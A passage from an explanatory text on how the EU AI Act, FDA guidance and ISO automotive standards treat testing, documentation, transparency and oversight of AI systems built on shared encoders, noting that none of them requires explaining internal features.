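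Most of the duties concern testing and documentation. Providers have to test against measures they set in advance (Article 9), examine their data for bias (Article 10) and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness (Article 15). The technical documentation has to cover any pre-trained components, including a shared encoder, and how the provider modified them (Annex IV). Article 25 requires providers to have a written agreement with the suppliers of most components about information and technical access, which gives a hospital-software company some leverage over the supplier of a closed encoder.

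Article 13 separately requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to come with instructions on its performance and known risks. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and interpret its output correctly. A provider could meet both requirements with clear instructions, tested error rates and a well-designed display, without identifying any features inside the encoder.

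Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. It lets people affected by certain decisions ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. It covers only the listed uses and doesn't require an explanation of how the network works internally. Emergency patient triage is on the list, so the collapsed-lung classifier might be covered if the hospital uses its flags to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

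The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant subgroups and plan how to monitor the device after release. Final guidance from December 2024 covers predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get specified changes authorised in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. A plan could include fine-tuning the head or the encoder, and would then commit the manufacturer to repeating the agreed tests. FDA guidance is not binding, and neither document calls for explaining individual features.

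The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law. Manufacturers also follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that fails to recognise an overturned lorry. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this work to AI and covers safety requirements, training data, testing, monitoring in use and the argument that the system is safe enough. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A manufacturer can include feature analysis in its safety argument, for instance to show that a braking error came from a cue it has since removed. It still needs test results showing that the vehicle now brakes correctly.
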